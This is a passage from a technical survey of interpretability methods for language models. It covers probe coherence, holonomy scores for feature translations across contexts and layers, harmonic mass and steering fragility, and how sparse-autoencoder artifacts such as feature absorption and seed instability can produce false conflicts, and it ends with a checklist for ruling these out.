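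They give three reasons for requiring coherence. First, standard theories of rational belief require it, and the philosopher Donald Davidson held that isolated attitudes that don't fit together are not beliefs. Second, a method that gives different results for two phrasings of the same claim is not measuring an attitude to that claim. Third, coherence lets us understand a model as having roughly one view of the world. If it scored "seven is larger than two" very differently from "two is smaller than seven", we could not say what it believed.

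Coherence is also useful in practice because an analyst can test it without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should sum to 1. But Herrmann and Levinstein consider coherence too weak to identify beliefs on its own, as the failures of contrast-consistent search illustrate.

Incoherent scores may reflect a bad probe rather than an incoherent model, and the evidence often favours this explanation. The reversed scores for negated sentences disappeared when Poulis and colleagues probed later layers of the same model. Dies and colleagues found that a simpler probe, which uses the difference between average activations, gave less coherent scores than their main probe on the same models and statements.

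An analyst who always gives this reply, rejecting every incoherent probe as a bad measurement, can never discover that a model has contradictory beliefs. Making coherence a strict part of the definition of belief creates the same problem, because a contradictory representation would not count as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein avoid this by treating coherence as a matter of degree and weighing it alongside the other requirements.

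An analyst can choose the probe and layer based on accuracy and evidence that the model uses the direction the probe reads, and reserve the logically related statements for the coherence test. Training the probe on the same constraints would spoil the test, because the probe could then find a coherent direction that the model does not use to represent truth. A faulty probe would be a less likely explanation for a violation if several accurate probes, trained on different data, violated the same constraint on the same statements, and the direction they read affected the model's answers. The training data would need to differ because probes trained on the same sentences can share the same mistake.

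## Comparing features around loops of contexts and layers

A probe direction that works in one setting can mislead in another, as the early-layer truth probes of Poulis and colleagues did on negated sentences. An analyst could still use such a direction after learning how to translate it from one kind of sentence to the other. With three or more contexts, however, the translations can contradict each other, so that translating a feature from context A to B, then to C and back to A gives a different feature.

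### Fitting a translation between two contexts

A transport is a fitted map that translates feature coordinates from one context or layer to another. Features may need translating because a network can store the same property along one direction in prose and another in computer code, and because successive layers recode the same information. Describing each context by its own main axes of variation also gives each one a different coordinate system, even if the network treats every context alike.

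The usual way to fit a transport is orthogonal Procrustes alignment. It needs matched pairs of points, such as the activations of the same sentences at two layers. If xᵢ and yᵢ are the coordinates of the i-th pair, the method finds the rotation R, possibly including a reflection, that minimizes

Σ |yᵢ − Rxᵢ|².

To find R, the analyst computes the matrix M = Σ yᵢxᵢᵀ and factors it as USVᵀ, where U and V are rotations or reflections and S only stretches along the axes. Dropping the stretch leaves R = UVᵀ. For example, if the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) match (0.94, 0.34) and (−0.34, 0.94), R is a 20-degree rotation. Doubling the coordinates of the matched points would not change R. A rotation can't describe a feature that grows stronger or spreads into its neighbours in the new context, so such changes appear only as a poor fit.

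### What a loop adds

Suppose an analyst describes each of three contexts, A, B and C, with two coordinates, and the transport from each context to the next rotates vectors by 20 degrees. Carrying a vector from A to B to C and back to A then rotates it by 60 degrees.

No single transport could reveal this, because a turn of 20 degrees from A to B may only mean that the analyst drew the axes differently in the two contexts. Turning B's axes by 20 degrees removes that turn, but the transport from B to C then becomes 40 degrees. Turning C's axes by 40 degrees then leaves 60 degrees on the way back to A. Changing the axes can move the 60 degrees around the loop but cannot remove them. This net change is the loop's holonomy. In a plane, the angles add up around the loop, like the margins in a ranking, but in higher dimensions the order of the turns also matters.

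Javidnia (2026), in *A Gauge Theory of Superposition*, measures the size of a holonomy matrix H in k dimensions by

D = ‖H − I‖ / √(2k),

where I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For the turn of 60 degrees, the squared entries of H − I sum to 2, so D = √2/2, or 0.71.

Javidnia gives the range of this score as 0 to 1, but the formula allows values up to √2. A half turn in a plane reverses every arrow, so H − I is −2 times the identity, its squared entries sum to 8, and D is 1.41. A random rotation typically gives a score of 1. *Gauge-Invariant Representation Holonomy* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026) divides by 2√k instead, which keeps the score between 0 and 1. On that scale, the 60-degree loop scores 0.5.

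Fitted transports are never exact, and their errors build up around a loop. A score above zero is therefore little evidence of a twist until the analyst knows what score the same procedure gives when there is none.

### Loops of images

In January 2026, Sevetlidis and Pavlidis published a method for following a network's features around a small circle of inputs. They start with an image, use its 512 nearest training images to choose a plane in pixel space, and place 12 points on a circle around the image. For each step along the circle, they collect other images with features near the midpoint of the step, fit a rotation by Procrustes alignment, and multiply the rotations.

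They prove that a layer that only applies a linear map and a fixed offset has zero holonomy, and that rotating the feature axes doesn't change the result. With a circle of radius 0.1, the average score was about 6 × 10⁻⁷ in the first hidden layer of a network for handwritten digits and 3 × 10⁻⁶ in the second. Removing the nonlinearities from a network reduced the average score to about 10⁻⁸. They conclude that the method detects curvature in learned representations.

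The printed formula does not support this conclusion. Procrustes alignment needs two sets of points, one for each end of a step. In this formula, Sevetlidis and Pavlidis use the same neighbouring images for both ends and subtract the same centre from them, so the two sets are identical. The best rotation from a set of points to itself is no rotation, whatever the network computes. If their code follows the formula, every loop has zero holonomy and the reported scores are rounding error. Neural networks commonly run with about seven significant digits, which would produce errors roughly as large as the reported scores.

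Some of Sevetlidis and Pavlidis's own controls support the same conclusion. In one digit network, a loop that never left its starting image scored 3.1 × 10⁻⁷, more than real loops with radii from 0.001 to 0.02, which scored about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. When they chose separate neighbours for the two ends of each step, the score rose by 0.22, several hundred thousand times the usual value. They attribute this increase to a bias that sharing neighbours removes, but sharing them also removes the signal. One result is harder to attribute to rounding. When they shifted a digit around a four-step loop, a network that handled shifts poorly scored about a thousand times higher than one that handled them well. Running the code on a network with a known twist would show whether the calculation differs from the formula.

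They also compared holonomy with robustness in 20 image classifiers, trained by four methods with five random seeds each. Holonomy correlated at 0.81 with accuracy on images altered to fool the network. After they controlled for accuracy on ordinary images, the correlation fell to between 0.22 and 0.28, depending on the attack, and they could not distinguish it from zero. Much of the original correlation depends on the networks trained on altered images. Those networks got only 12% of ordinary images right but 68% of altered ones, which suggests a fault in the training or the test, since an attack should lower accuracy.

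### Clusters of contexts in a language model

Javidnia (March 2026) looks for loops among the contexts in which a language model processes text. The main experiment uses about 200,000 activations from layer 16 of Llama 3.2 3B, from encyclopedia articles, web pages and computer code. An algorithm groups them into 128 clusters, and each cluster has its own 32 axes, the directions in which its activations vary most. Javidnia then links neighbouring clusters and measures three ways a single description of the features might fail.

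Overload occurs when a cluster has more active features than dimensions to hold them. Javidnia measures it with an overload ratio, which divides the typical number of active features by the effective number of dimensions that affect the next-word prediction. The effective number is computed from a Fisher metric like the one behind the frustration score. Overload forces features to overlap by a minimum amount. For k unit vectors in r dimensions, the squared cosines over all ordered pairs of distinct vectors sum to at least k²/r − k. For three vectors in a plane, this minimum is 1.5, which they reach when they are 120 degrees apart. Using a weighted version of this bound, Javidnia guarantees some interference in 35 of the 40 clusters examined, though that result partly reflects the choice to fit 256 directions in every cluster. The overload ratio correlated with measured interference in Llama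 (0.63), but almost not at all in Qwen 2.5 3B (0.03) or Gemma 2 2B (−0.08).

Javidnia measures mismatch between neighbouring clusters by comparing two estimates of the same transport. One is the rotation that best lines up the two clusters' axes. The other comes from a regression on activations near the border, which predicts their coordinates in one cluster from their coordinates in the other. The average disagreement was 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two estimates would be identical if both clusters' axes spanned the same 32-dimensional subspace, because each would convert the same points from one set of axes to the other. A mismatch therefore shows that neighbouring clusters vary in partly different directions, which can happen without any feature changing its meaning.

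The third measure is holonomy. The largest connected group has 90 clusters and 173 links, so it contains a very large number of loops. Javidnia reduces the work with a spanning tree, a set of 89 links that connects all 90 clusters without forming a loop. Starting from one cluster, the procedure follows the tree and turns each cluster's axes so that every tree link becomes the identity. Each of the 84 remaining links closes one loop with the tree, and the rotation left on that link is the loop's holonomy. In the three-context example above, new axes in B and C likewise left a rotation of 60 degrees on the link back to A.

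The rotations left on the 84 links matched the loop products to about six decimal places. The theorem holds for any rotations placed on the links, including random ones, so the match only confirms the arithmetic, though Javidnia treats it as evidence that holonomy isn't an artefact of the coordinates. The average score was 0.554, which is what a matrix that turned every direction by about 46 degrees would score.

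As a control, Javidnia replaced each cluster's axes with random ones. The average holonomy rose to 1.002 and the highest score to 1.045, both above the stated maximum of 1. An average near 1 is expected for random rotations, and the lower average with the real axes shows that they are related to one another. The control does not show what score a representation without twist would get. Measuring that would require a case with known zero holonomy, such as artificial activations built from one dictionary and run through the same clustering and fitting.

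The matrices that Javidnia multiplies around each loop are also a problem. Each link's matrix goes out to the next cluster by the regression estimate and comes back by the reverse of the other estimate, so it ends in the coordinates where it began and isn't a transport between clusters. Suppose that in a plane, each of three such round trips leaves a rotation of 20 degrees, for a loop total of 60. The sign of an axis is a convention, but reversing one axis in one cluster changes that cluster's rotation to −20 degrees and the total to 20. With real transports, the reversal would affect both the link into the cluster and the link out of it, and the two effects would cancel. The published holonomy scores can therefore depend on the choice of axes.

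A simple calculation suggests that they mostly restate the mismatch between neighbours. If d is the mismatch score of a link and the mismatches along a loop have unrelated directions, a loop of L links should have a holonomy score of about

√(1 − (1 − 2d²)ᴸ).

The table applies this formula to the six layers that Javidnia tested, assuming loops of four links.

| Layer of Llama 3.2 3B | Median mismatch between neighbours | Holonomy expected from mismatch alone | Average holonomy reported |
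|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.262 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.214 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 12 | 0.162 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| 16 | 0.206 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.208 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| 24 | 0.225 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

The assumed length of four was chosen because it fits, and real loops vary in length. Still, this single length fits closely at five of the six layers, so the loops appear to add little information beyond the comparisons of neighbours.

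The scores are reproducible. Across five random seeds, the average at layer 16 stayed between 0.54 and 0.56, and it barely changed with the regression settings or the number of links per cluster. Dropping poorly determined transports lowered the average to 0.46, but left only 17 loops. These checks make random sampling error an unlikely explanation for the scores, but they don't rule out a constant bias in the procedure.

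### Paraphrases at a single layer

In *Gluing Local Contexts into Global Meaning* (October 2026), Grant and Wang compare sentences that mean the same thing, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "Paris is home to the Eiffel Tower". They organize the comparisons as a sheaf, which attaches a set of possible values to every item and every link, along with rules for translating an item's value into the terms of each of its links. The items' values are globally consistent if the translations from both ends agree on every link.

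Here the items are sentences, their values are activations, and each link joins two paraphrases. The same matrix P reduces each activation to a shorter list of numbers, and the difference between the two lists is the disagreement on that link. Consistent features are directions in which these disagreements are small.

With one layer and separate pairs of paraphrases, the links form no loops, so nothing can be inconsistent around one. Grant and Wang prove that their method then reduces to a familiar calculation. If Δᵢ is the difference between the activations of the i-th pair and N is the number of pairs, the matrix they analyse is PᵀCP, where

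C = (1/N) Σ ΔᵢΔᵢᵀ.

C is the within-pair covariance, which measures how much the representation varies along each direction when only the wording changes. The directions with the least variation may encode content that paraphrasing doesn't change.

Grant and Wang used these directions to match new phrasings to the right fact among facts of the same type. Averaged over eight models, 20 low-variation directions gave 82% accuracy, compared with 65% for the whole activation. Linking all the paraphrases of a fact in a ring raised accuracy by another 6.5 percentage points, but an open chain with the same number of links did about as well. The improvement came from using more paraphrases together, not from closing the ring, because the difference that closes a ring is the sum of the differences along the chain.

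But a direction can change with the wording and still be necessary for recalling a fact. Mistral-7B correctly completed 47% of a set of factual prompts, and none after Grant and Wang removed the 20 directions that varied most between paraphrases. Removing random directions of matched variance had no such effect.

### Stacking the layers

Grant and Wang create loops by placing several layers in one grid, where each sentence has a point at every layer. Horizontal links join paraphrases within a layer, and vertical links join the same sentence at successive layers. N pairs and L layers give N(L − 1) independent squares, so 30 pairs and two layers give 30.

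A Procrustes rotation R, fitted to all the sentences together, maps one layer's coordinates to the next layer's. The value on a horizontal link is the difference between the paraphrases' positions. The value on a vertical link is the sentence's position at the upper layer minus its rotated position from the lower one. Grant and Wang then apply the Hodge decomposition that separates scores from cycles in a ranking. They define the harmonic mass as the share of the total squared value in the part that runs around the squares. With two layers, random values would give a harmonic mass of 0.25.

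They read a nonzero sum around a square as a sign that the step to the next layer doesn't commute with paraphrasing, meaning that paraphrasing and then moving up a layer gives a different result from moving up first. The algebra gives a narrower meaning. Let a and b be the positions of two paraphrases at the lower layer, and a′ and b′ their positions at the upper layer. Going around the square gives

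(b − a) + (b′ − Rb) − (b′ − a′) − (a′ − Ra) = (b − a) − R(b − a).

The upper-layer positions cancel, so the remainder depends only on the difference between the paraphrases at the lower layer and on how far R is from the identity. Grant and Wang note that only this term can contribute to the harmonic mass. A layer that rotated every sentence identically would treat paraphrases consistently but could still have a large harmonic mass. Reversing the sign of one axis at one layer would also change R, and therefore the mass, without changing the network. A more direct test would compare R(b − a) with b′ − a′ to see whether the layer transforms the difference between paraphrases as the fitted rotation predicts.

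Grant and Wang also measured holonomy itself, on loops that connect paraphrases of one fact or different facts of the same type. On Javidnia's scale, activations from the four models they tested scored between 0.63 and 0.78. When they randomly reassigned paraphrases among facts of the same type and refitted everything, the scores were between 0.61 and 0.71, and none of the four differences was significant. The scores also fell as they used more tokens per sentence, so part of each score was noise from fitting. Their procedure correctly gave almost zero on artificial data without a twist, a kind of control that Javidnia's experiments lacked.

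### Harmonic mass and steering fragility

Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. This disrupts some models more than others. To measure steering fragility, Grant and Wang add a random vector 0.3 times as long as a typical activation, about five eighths of the way through the network, and record the percentage of continuations that still contain the correct fact. A lower percentage means a more fragile model.

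| Model | Facts kept under random steering | Harmonic mass, 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 39.4% | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.0008 |
| Llama-3-8B | 36.0% | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 34.3% | 0.0001 | 0.018 | 0.016 | 0.096 |
| Phi-2 | 27.5% | 0.033 | 0.126 | 0.109 | 0.067 |
| GPT-2 | 9.1% | 0.036 | 0.107 | 0.083 | – |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.2% | 0.079 | 0.071 | 0.047 | 0.028 |

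With two layers, the rank correlation between harmonic mass and fragility is 0.90 (one-sided p = 0.014). The two measurements use different texts, so they don't share sampling errors from the same sentences. The three models with the lowest mass are also the three that keep the most facts. This holds for up to eight layers, and it also held when Grant and Wang used 80 sentence pairs and 128 dimensions instead of 30 pairs and 8 dimensions.

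The evidence is still limited because the correlation has only six data points and depends on the number of layers. It falls to 0.77 with four or eight layers, where the same test gives p = 0.051, and to 0.60 with 16 layers and five models. Much of this change comes from Qwen-2.5-7B, whose mass rises from 0.0001 with two layers, tied for the lowest value, to 0.096 with 16, the highest. Since the measure depends on how each layer's axes align with the next layer's, a reversal or reordering of axes at some layer could produce this jump.

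The measure of fragility also mixes the effect of steering with the model's unsteered accuracy. GPT-2 correctly completed only 15% of a sample of these factual prompts without steering, compared with about 47% for Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. Its low score therefore partly reflects prompts it fails even without steering. Dividing each model's score by its unsteered accuracy on the same prompts would correct this.

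Grant and Wang say that more models are needed before anyone uses harmonic mass to predict fragility. An analyst can also measure fragility directly by steering a model with a random vector. Their more practical result uses the paraphrase directions at a single layer. On Llama-2-7B, a steering vector built from these directions kept 31% of facts, while a random vector of the same length kept 4%. On Mistral-7B, the best such vector kept 42%, about the same as the 39% kept by a random one.

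### Whether one dictionary can serve every context

Analysts usually train one sparse autoencoder on all kinds of text and use its dictionary everywhere. Javidnia argues that a single dictionary can fail to work everywhere, and that researchers should instead build an atlas, a collection of local feature descriptions with translations between them. On this view, features are consistent within a context and perhaps between neighbouring contexts, but no single description covers the whole network. Javidnia argues that if translation depends on the route taken (holonomy), no choice of axes can make all the translations trivial at once.

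That conclusion is correct for the local axes but doesn't extend to a dictionary for the whole activation space. Suppose a traveller carries an arrow over the Earth's surface without ever turning it relative to the ground. The arrow starts at the North Pole, pointing along the Greenwich meridian. The traveller follows that meridian to the equator, goes a quarter of the way round the equator to the east, and returns straight to the pole. The arrow points south all the way along the equator, but back at the pole it has turned by 90 degrees. No flat map can remove this effect, yet three coordinates in space describe the arrow's direction at every point of the journey. The result depends on the path because the traveller uses only the two dimensions along the ground. Each of Javidnia's clusters likewise uses only 32 axes in a space of 3,072 dimensions, while a sparse autoencoder works with the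 whole activation.

Ordinary nonlinearity is a plausible explanation for any real holonomy. A nonlinear layer can make the directions in which activations vary differ from place to place, so translations between them can depend on the route. Linear layers have zero holonomy, which fits this explanation. Holonomy of this kind doesn't make the network itself inconsistent, because the same input always produces the same activation, whatever inputs came before it on the analyst's loop. Javidnia lists a related limitation, that a nonzero score rules out a consistent set of axes only for the chosen transports and comparison maps.

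The evidence better supports a weaker version of the local view, that features and probes fitted in one context often transfer poorly to others, as the early-layer truth probes show. But researchers can detect this without loops by testing a probe on the new context. The low-variation directions that Grant and Wang found show that some information stays stable across phrasings. However, directions fitted to paraphrases from other kinds of text were only 56% to 60% accurate on facts, compared with 82% for directions fitted to facts.

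Comparing dictionaries would address the disagreement more directly. An analyst could train one dictionary on all the text and a separate dictionary for each cluster, with the same total number of directions and the same number active at a time, then replace the model's activations on new text with each reconstruction and measure how much its predictions worsened. If the local dictionaries did clearly better, that would be evidence for an atlas. None of the three papers makes this comparison.

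Interventions could test whether path dependence affects the network's output. An analyst could carry a feature's direction from A to C by two routes, add each version to the activations in C, and compare the effects on the output with those of a direction fitted directly in C. If the two versions had the same effect, the difference between them would lie in directions that don't affect what the later layers compute.

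## Ruling out conflicts produced by the measurement

A test can indicate a contradiction in a network that has none. Truth probes on early layers made a Llama model look inconsistent about Paris, and Javidnia's published loop scores can change when an analyst reverses an arbitrary axis. Those faults are specific to particular methods, but any test that compares many features can also produce false contradictions because of noisy signs, the search for the largest conflict, relations measured on different inputs, or dictionaries whose features differ from the network's own.

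### How many conflicts chance produces

Random signs frustrate about half of all triples, so 100 unrelated features, which form 161,700 triples, would produce about 80,850 frustrated ones. The standard deviation across random draws is only about 200.

For cosines, the baseline should come from random directions in the same number of dimensions. One half is slightly too high, because the cosines in one set of vectors limit each other. Random directions in 100 dimensions give about 47.5%, or 76,700 triples, so an analyst who expected 80,850 would wrongly conclude that they were unusually consistent.

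Noise also adds conflicts to a network whose true relations are balanced. If each measured sign is wrong with probability q, independently of the others, the share of triples that look frustrated is

(1 − (1 − 2q)³) / 2.

An error rate of 10% makes 24% of triples look frustrated. Even a rate of 1% creates about 4,750 false conflicts among 100 features.

Most of these false conflicts involve weak links, whose signs are easy to get wrong. An analyst can remove many of them by putting a confidence interval on each link and dropping any link whose interval includes zero. With 1,000 independent inputs, the 95% interval for a correlation near zero extends about 0.06 to either side. But 100 features have 4,950 pairs, and if all were unrelated, about 250 would still pass this test by chance. They would form about 20 complete triples, half of them frustrated. Raising the threshold to 0.14 lowers the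 chance of any false link to about 5%. The same limit applies to false triples among all 161,700, since each would contain at least one false link.

Testing whether two features exclude each other takes far more data when the features are rarely active. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the features its sparse autoencoders learned reliably from GPT-2 were active on 0.44% of tokens (words or word fragments) on average. Two unrelated features with this frequency would be active together on about two tokens in a sample of 100,000, and there is a 14% chance that the sample would contain no such token. An analyst who took a count of zero as proof of exclusion would therefore find many false exclusions.

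### Searching for the largest conflict

Parisini and colleagues score a pair of concepts by multiplying each frustrating direction's similarities to the two concepts and taking the largest absolute value. This score grows with the number of directions searched, even if they are all random. In 768 dimensions, it is typically about 0.003 for a dictionary of 60 random directions, 0.005 for 300 and 0.010 for 16,384. Chance values can be much larger for task-aligned similarities if the classifier's gradients vary along only a few dimensions.

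Choosing a direction using half the inputs and scoring it on the other half shrinks results that came from noise in the first half. But a random direction that happens to overlap with both concepts will still overlap with them in the second half. Scoring random dictionaries of the same size accounts for both noise and chance overlap.

Choosing among several measures creates the same bias. To address it, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, chose their measure on one set of data and tested it on another. They studied how dictionaries represent families of words, such as "fruit" and its members. A family's size largely determined its score on the measure they had preregistered, so they developed another on 50 families, then froze every step of the analysis and applied it to new families. The new measure's correlation with the ordering their theory predicted weakened from −0.68 to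 −0.61 at one layer and from −0.93 to −0.91 at another, so selection had probably inflated the original results only slightly.

Testing every triple separately against randomized data is rarely practical. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that B randomized draws cannot give a p-value below 1/(B + 1), so 20 draws are enough for one test at the 5% level. Correcting for 161,700 tests, one per triple, would take more than three million draws. An analyst can instead compute one number for the whole network, such as the size of the largest conflict, and compare it with the same number in each draw.

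### Relations measured on different inputs

When each correlation is estimated from a separate sample, sampling error alone can produce correlations that cannot all hold at once. Suppose three features have true correlations of −0.5, the lowest value that all three can share. Each estimate will fall slightly above or below −0.5, and about half the time the three estimates will be impossible together. With more data, these violations get smaller but occur just as often.

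Missing labels can accidentally lead to a set of correlations that no single dataset could produce. Statistical software often calculates each correlation from the inputs that have both labels, so every pair uses a different subset. An impossible set is a sign of this problem, and restricting the analysis to inputs with all the labels solves it.

A sign conflict can come from the measurement even when the values of all three relations look possible, so an analyst who finds a frustrated triple in patched data should remeasure all three relations on shared inputs.

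### General features that fail to fire

The word "short" starts with S, but in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, the "short" feature can be active while the "starts with S" feature is not, which looks like a broken implication. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this fault "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption*.

Training an autoencoder for sparsity rewards it for building a general feature's direction into a more specific feature. Suppose the network's directions for "short" and "starts with S" have length 1 and are at right angles. With a separate feature for each, the autoencoder needs two activations of 1 to represent the word "short", for a total of 2. If its "short" feature instead points halfway between the two directions, a single activation of 1.41 reconstructs the same vector. The "starts with S" feature must then be inactive on this word, or the reconstruction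 would contain too much of the "starts with S" direction.

Chanin and colleagues demonstrated the effect with four artificial features at right angles. One was active on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features were active independently of each other, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one of the rarer features was active only when the common one was, the autoencoder learned to switch off the common feature whenever the rarer one was active.

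Absorption can reverse the sign of a relation. In this example, the common feature and the rarer one that depends on it have a true correlation of +0.40, but their learned versions are never active together and so have a correlation of −0.11. Both learned versions still correlate positively with the true common feature, at +0.87 and +0.40. An analyst who added an accurate probe for that feature would therefore find a frustrated triple, even though the true features form a consistent hierarchy.

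The same thing happened in a language model, Gemma 2 2B. One dictionary feature was active on most words starting with S but not on "short", where a more specific feature was active instead. The specific feature's direction was about a fifth as similar to a "starts with S" probe as the general feature's, but its activation was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction. Setting the specific feature to zero greatly weakened the model's preference for the correct letter, but had no significant effect if Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the feature beforehand. The model was therefore still using the first-letter information that the general feature had missed.

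They found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably underestimates the problem, because it counts only cases in which the general feature does not activate at all and one other feature has by far the largest effect. *SAEBench* (2025) extended the measure to cover partial absorption and absorption shared among several features.

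Later dictionaries reduced absorption. Matryoshka autoencoders train nested dictionaries, the smallest of which captures the most general features. In tests in *Tree SAE* (2026), Matryoshka dictionaries and a new tree-structured design both did well compared with the common TopK type, which keeps only the k strongest features for each input. A design based on matching pursuit, which picks features one at a time, did worse than TopK. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that absorption was lower in a hierarchical design and rose more slowly as the dictionary grew. None of these designs guarantees that absorption is absent, so a broken implication between features still needs a separate check. If a probe for the general property detects it on inputs where the general feature is inactive, the fault is probably in the dictionary.

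A dictionary can also merge specific features into a general one. In the model that Zhang and colleagues analysed, k members of a family are active together, and each has a shared part and a distinct part of length α. If every active feature costs λ, separate features cost λk. A single family feature costs λ + α²k, because it leaves the distinct parts unexplained. It is therefore cheaper when

λ > α²k / (k − 1).

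With two active members and α² = 0.5, a penalty above 1 favours merging them. An analyst could then not test any relation between "apple" and "banana", because the dictionary would contain only "fruit". TopK autoencoders trained on artificial data switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings.

### Features that change with the random seed

Two sparse autoencoders that differ only in their random starting weights can learn different features from the same activations. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the features of such autoencoders one to one. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. Two autoencoders with about 33,000 features each, trained on Pythia 160M, shared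 42% of their features. Two with about 131,000 each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. When nine autoencoders were trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the features in one appeared in none of the others.

Conflicts are harder to reproduce than individual features because all three features in a triple have to reappear. If each feature independently has a 42% chance of reappearing, only about 7% of triples can be tested again in the other dictionary.

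Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other dictionaries contained a match for it, and unstable if at most 5% did. They also compared several types of autoencoder, each with 16,384 features.

| Type of autoencoder | Average active features | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
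|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on total activation | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK, trained at several sparsity levels | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU, with a learned threshold per feature | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The most stable type of dictionary reconstructed the activations worst, so a more reproducible dictionary is not necessarily more accurate. More training reduced the unstable share of the TopK dictionary, but about 8% remained unstable.

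These figures are higher than those of Paulo and Belrose partly because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions and let several features share a match. The models, layers and dictionary sizes also differed. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) reports a consistency of 0.80 for TopK dictionaries trained with suitable choices, measured as a mean correlation rather than a share of features. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the average cosine and the share of features that match under both a lenient and a strict criterion, which makes results easier to compare.

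Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features occupy similar subspaces in different dictionaries, so they are not pure noise. This suggests that autoencoders trained from different seeds divide the same region along different axes. The choice of axes alone can create or remove a conflict. If one seed produces three directions in a plane at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, their cosines are 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, and the triple is frustrated. If another seed produces directions in the same plane at 0, 40 and 80 degrees, all three cosines are positive and the conflict disappears.

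A conflict that persists when the seed changes can still be an artifact of the measurement. Absorption comes from the training objective, so it can recur with every seed. The analyst therefore also needs to try another type of dictionary or replace the features with probes.

### What each null model preserves

In 2009, researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people while scanning its brain, and a standard analysis found apparent responses to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a similar result with a language model whose weights were random. Without correction for multiple comparisons, some of its activations correlated with the sentiment of film reviews, and a probe predicted the sentiment better than chance. Correction can remove the false correlations, but a probe's success is harder to dismiss because a random network still passes on information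 about the words in its input. The probe's accuracy should therefore be compared with that of a probe on another random network rather than with chance.

A null model is useful only if it keeps the suspected cause of a false conflict and removes the structure the analyst claims to have found.

| Null model | What it preserves | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Random signs on the links | Which items have links, and how strong the links are | The pattern of signs |
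| Weights shuffled within layers | Each layer's set of weights | Which weight belongs to which connection |
| Untrained network | The architecture and the inputs | Everything learned |
| Random directions or bases | The numbers of directions and dimensions | Their relation to the activations |
| Autoencoder with a frozen random dictionary | The trained network's activations | The learned dictionary directions |
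| Labels permuted separately for each concept | The activations and each label's frequency | The labels' relations to the inputs and to each other |
| Labels permuted together | The activations and the relations among labels | The labels' relations to the inputs |

Suppose an analyst finds a conflict among three probes. Permuting each concept's labels separately shows how often probes trained on meaningless labels conflict. To test whether the relations among the labels are enough to produce the conflict, the analyst can instead permute the labels together, giving each input another input's full set of labels.

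Some randomizations leave the measured quantity unchanged. For example, rotating all the activations and feature directions together preserves every cosine, so it cannot serve as a null model for a test based on cosines. Other randomizations break the network. Activations sometimes vanished or exploded in Wendin and colleagues' shuffled networks, so they used newly drawn weights to study outputs.

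Shuffled weights and random bases both scored higher for conflict than the real ones, which is evidence of order in the trained networks. The real ones would have to score higher to support a claim that training created a conflict.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) provide a demanding comparison for conflicts among dictionary features. They trained autoencoders with the dictionary or the encoder fixed at random values, or with each dictionary direction kept close to its random starting point. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for causal editing, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained autoencoders. High scores on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that a dictionary contains the network's own features. However, the directions kept close to their starting points are only partly random. They must keep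 a cosine of at least 0.8 with their initial values, so each can still gain a learned component of length up to 0.6, which is large in a space with thousands of dimensions.

Their test on artificial data with 3,200 known features of varying frequency gives more direct evidence. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three, including Matryoshka, recovered only 7% to 9%. A dictionary can thus reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the features whose relations the analyst wants to test.

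Reproducibility distinguishes trained networks from random ones better than interpretability does. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a randomly initialized GPT-2, few features were stable across seeds, but automatic explanations of the features could still score highly.

A null model can also omit a relevant cause. Zhang and colleagues replaced the members of each word family with members of other families. None of the 500 replacements matched the original result, which gave a p-value of 0.002, the lowest possible with 500 replacements. But the replacements did not match the originals in word frequency and several other properties at once, so those properties could still explain part of the result.

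### A checklist

The order of the steps matters because a later step can't correct an error left by an earlier one. For example, intervals don't help if each relation was measured on different inputs.

1. **Fix the relation and the standard beforehand.** Decide whether the test concerns cosines, correlations or influences, how many groups the items may form, how strong a link must be to count, and which number will summarize the conflict. If the planned measure fails, report it alongside its replacement.
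2. **Estimate all relations on the same inputs.** Exclude inputs that lack any of the labels, and set some data aside for the final test.
3. **Put an interval on every sign.** Resample whole documents instead of single tokens, because tokens from the same document are not independent. Treat a link as absent if its interval includes zero.
4. **Correct for the number of triples.** Either make the intervals wide enough to cover all pairs at once, or test a single summary of the whole network. If the test searches a dictionary for the worst conflict, search random dictionaries of the same size too.
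5. **Repeat the test across seeds and dictionaries.** Include at least two types of autoencoder, and use probes to check any general feature that seems to break an implication. Report how many triples could be matched as well as how many kept their signs.
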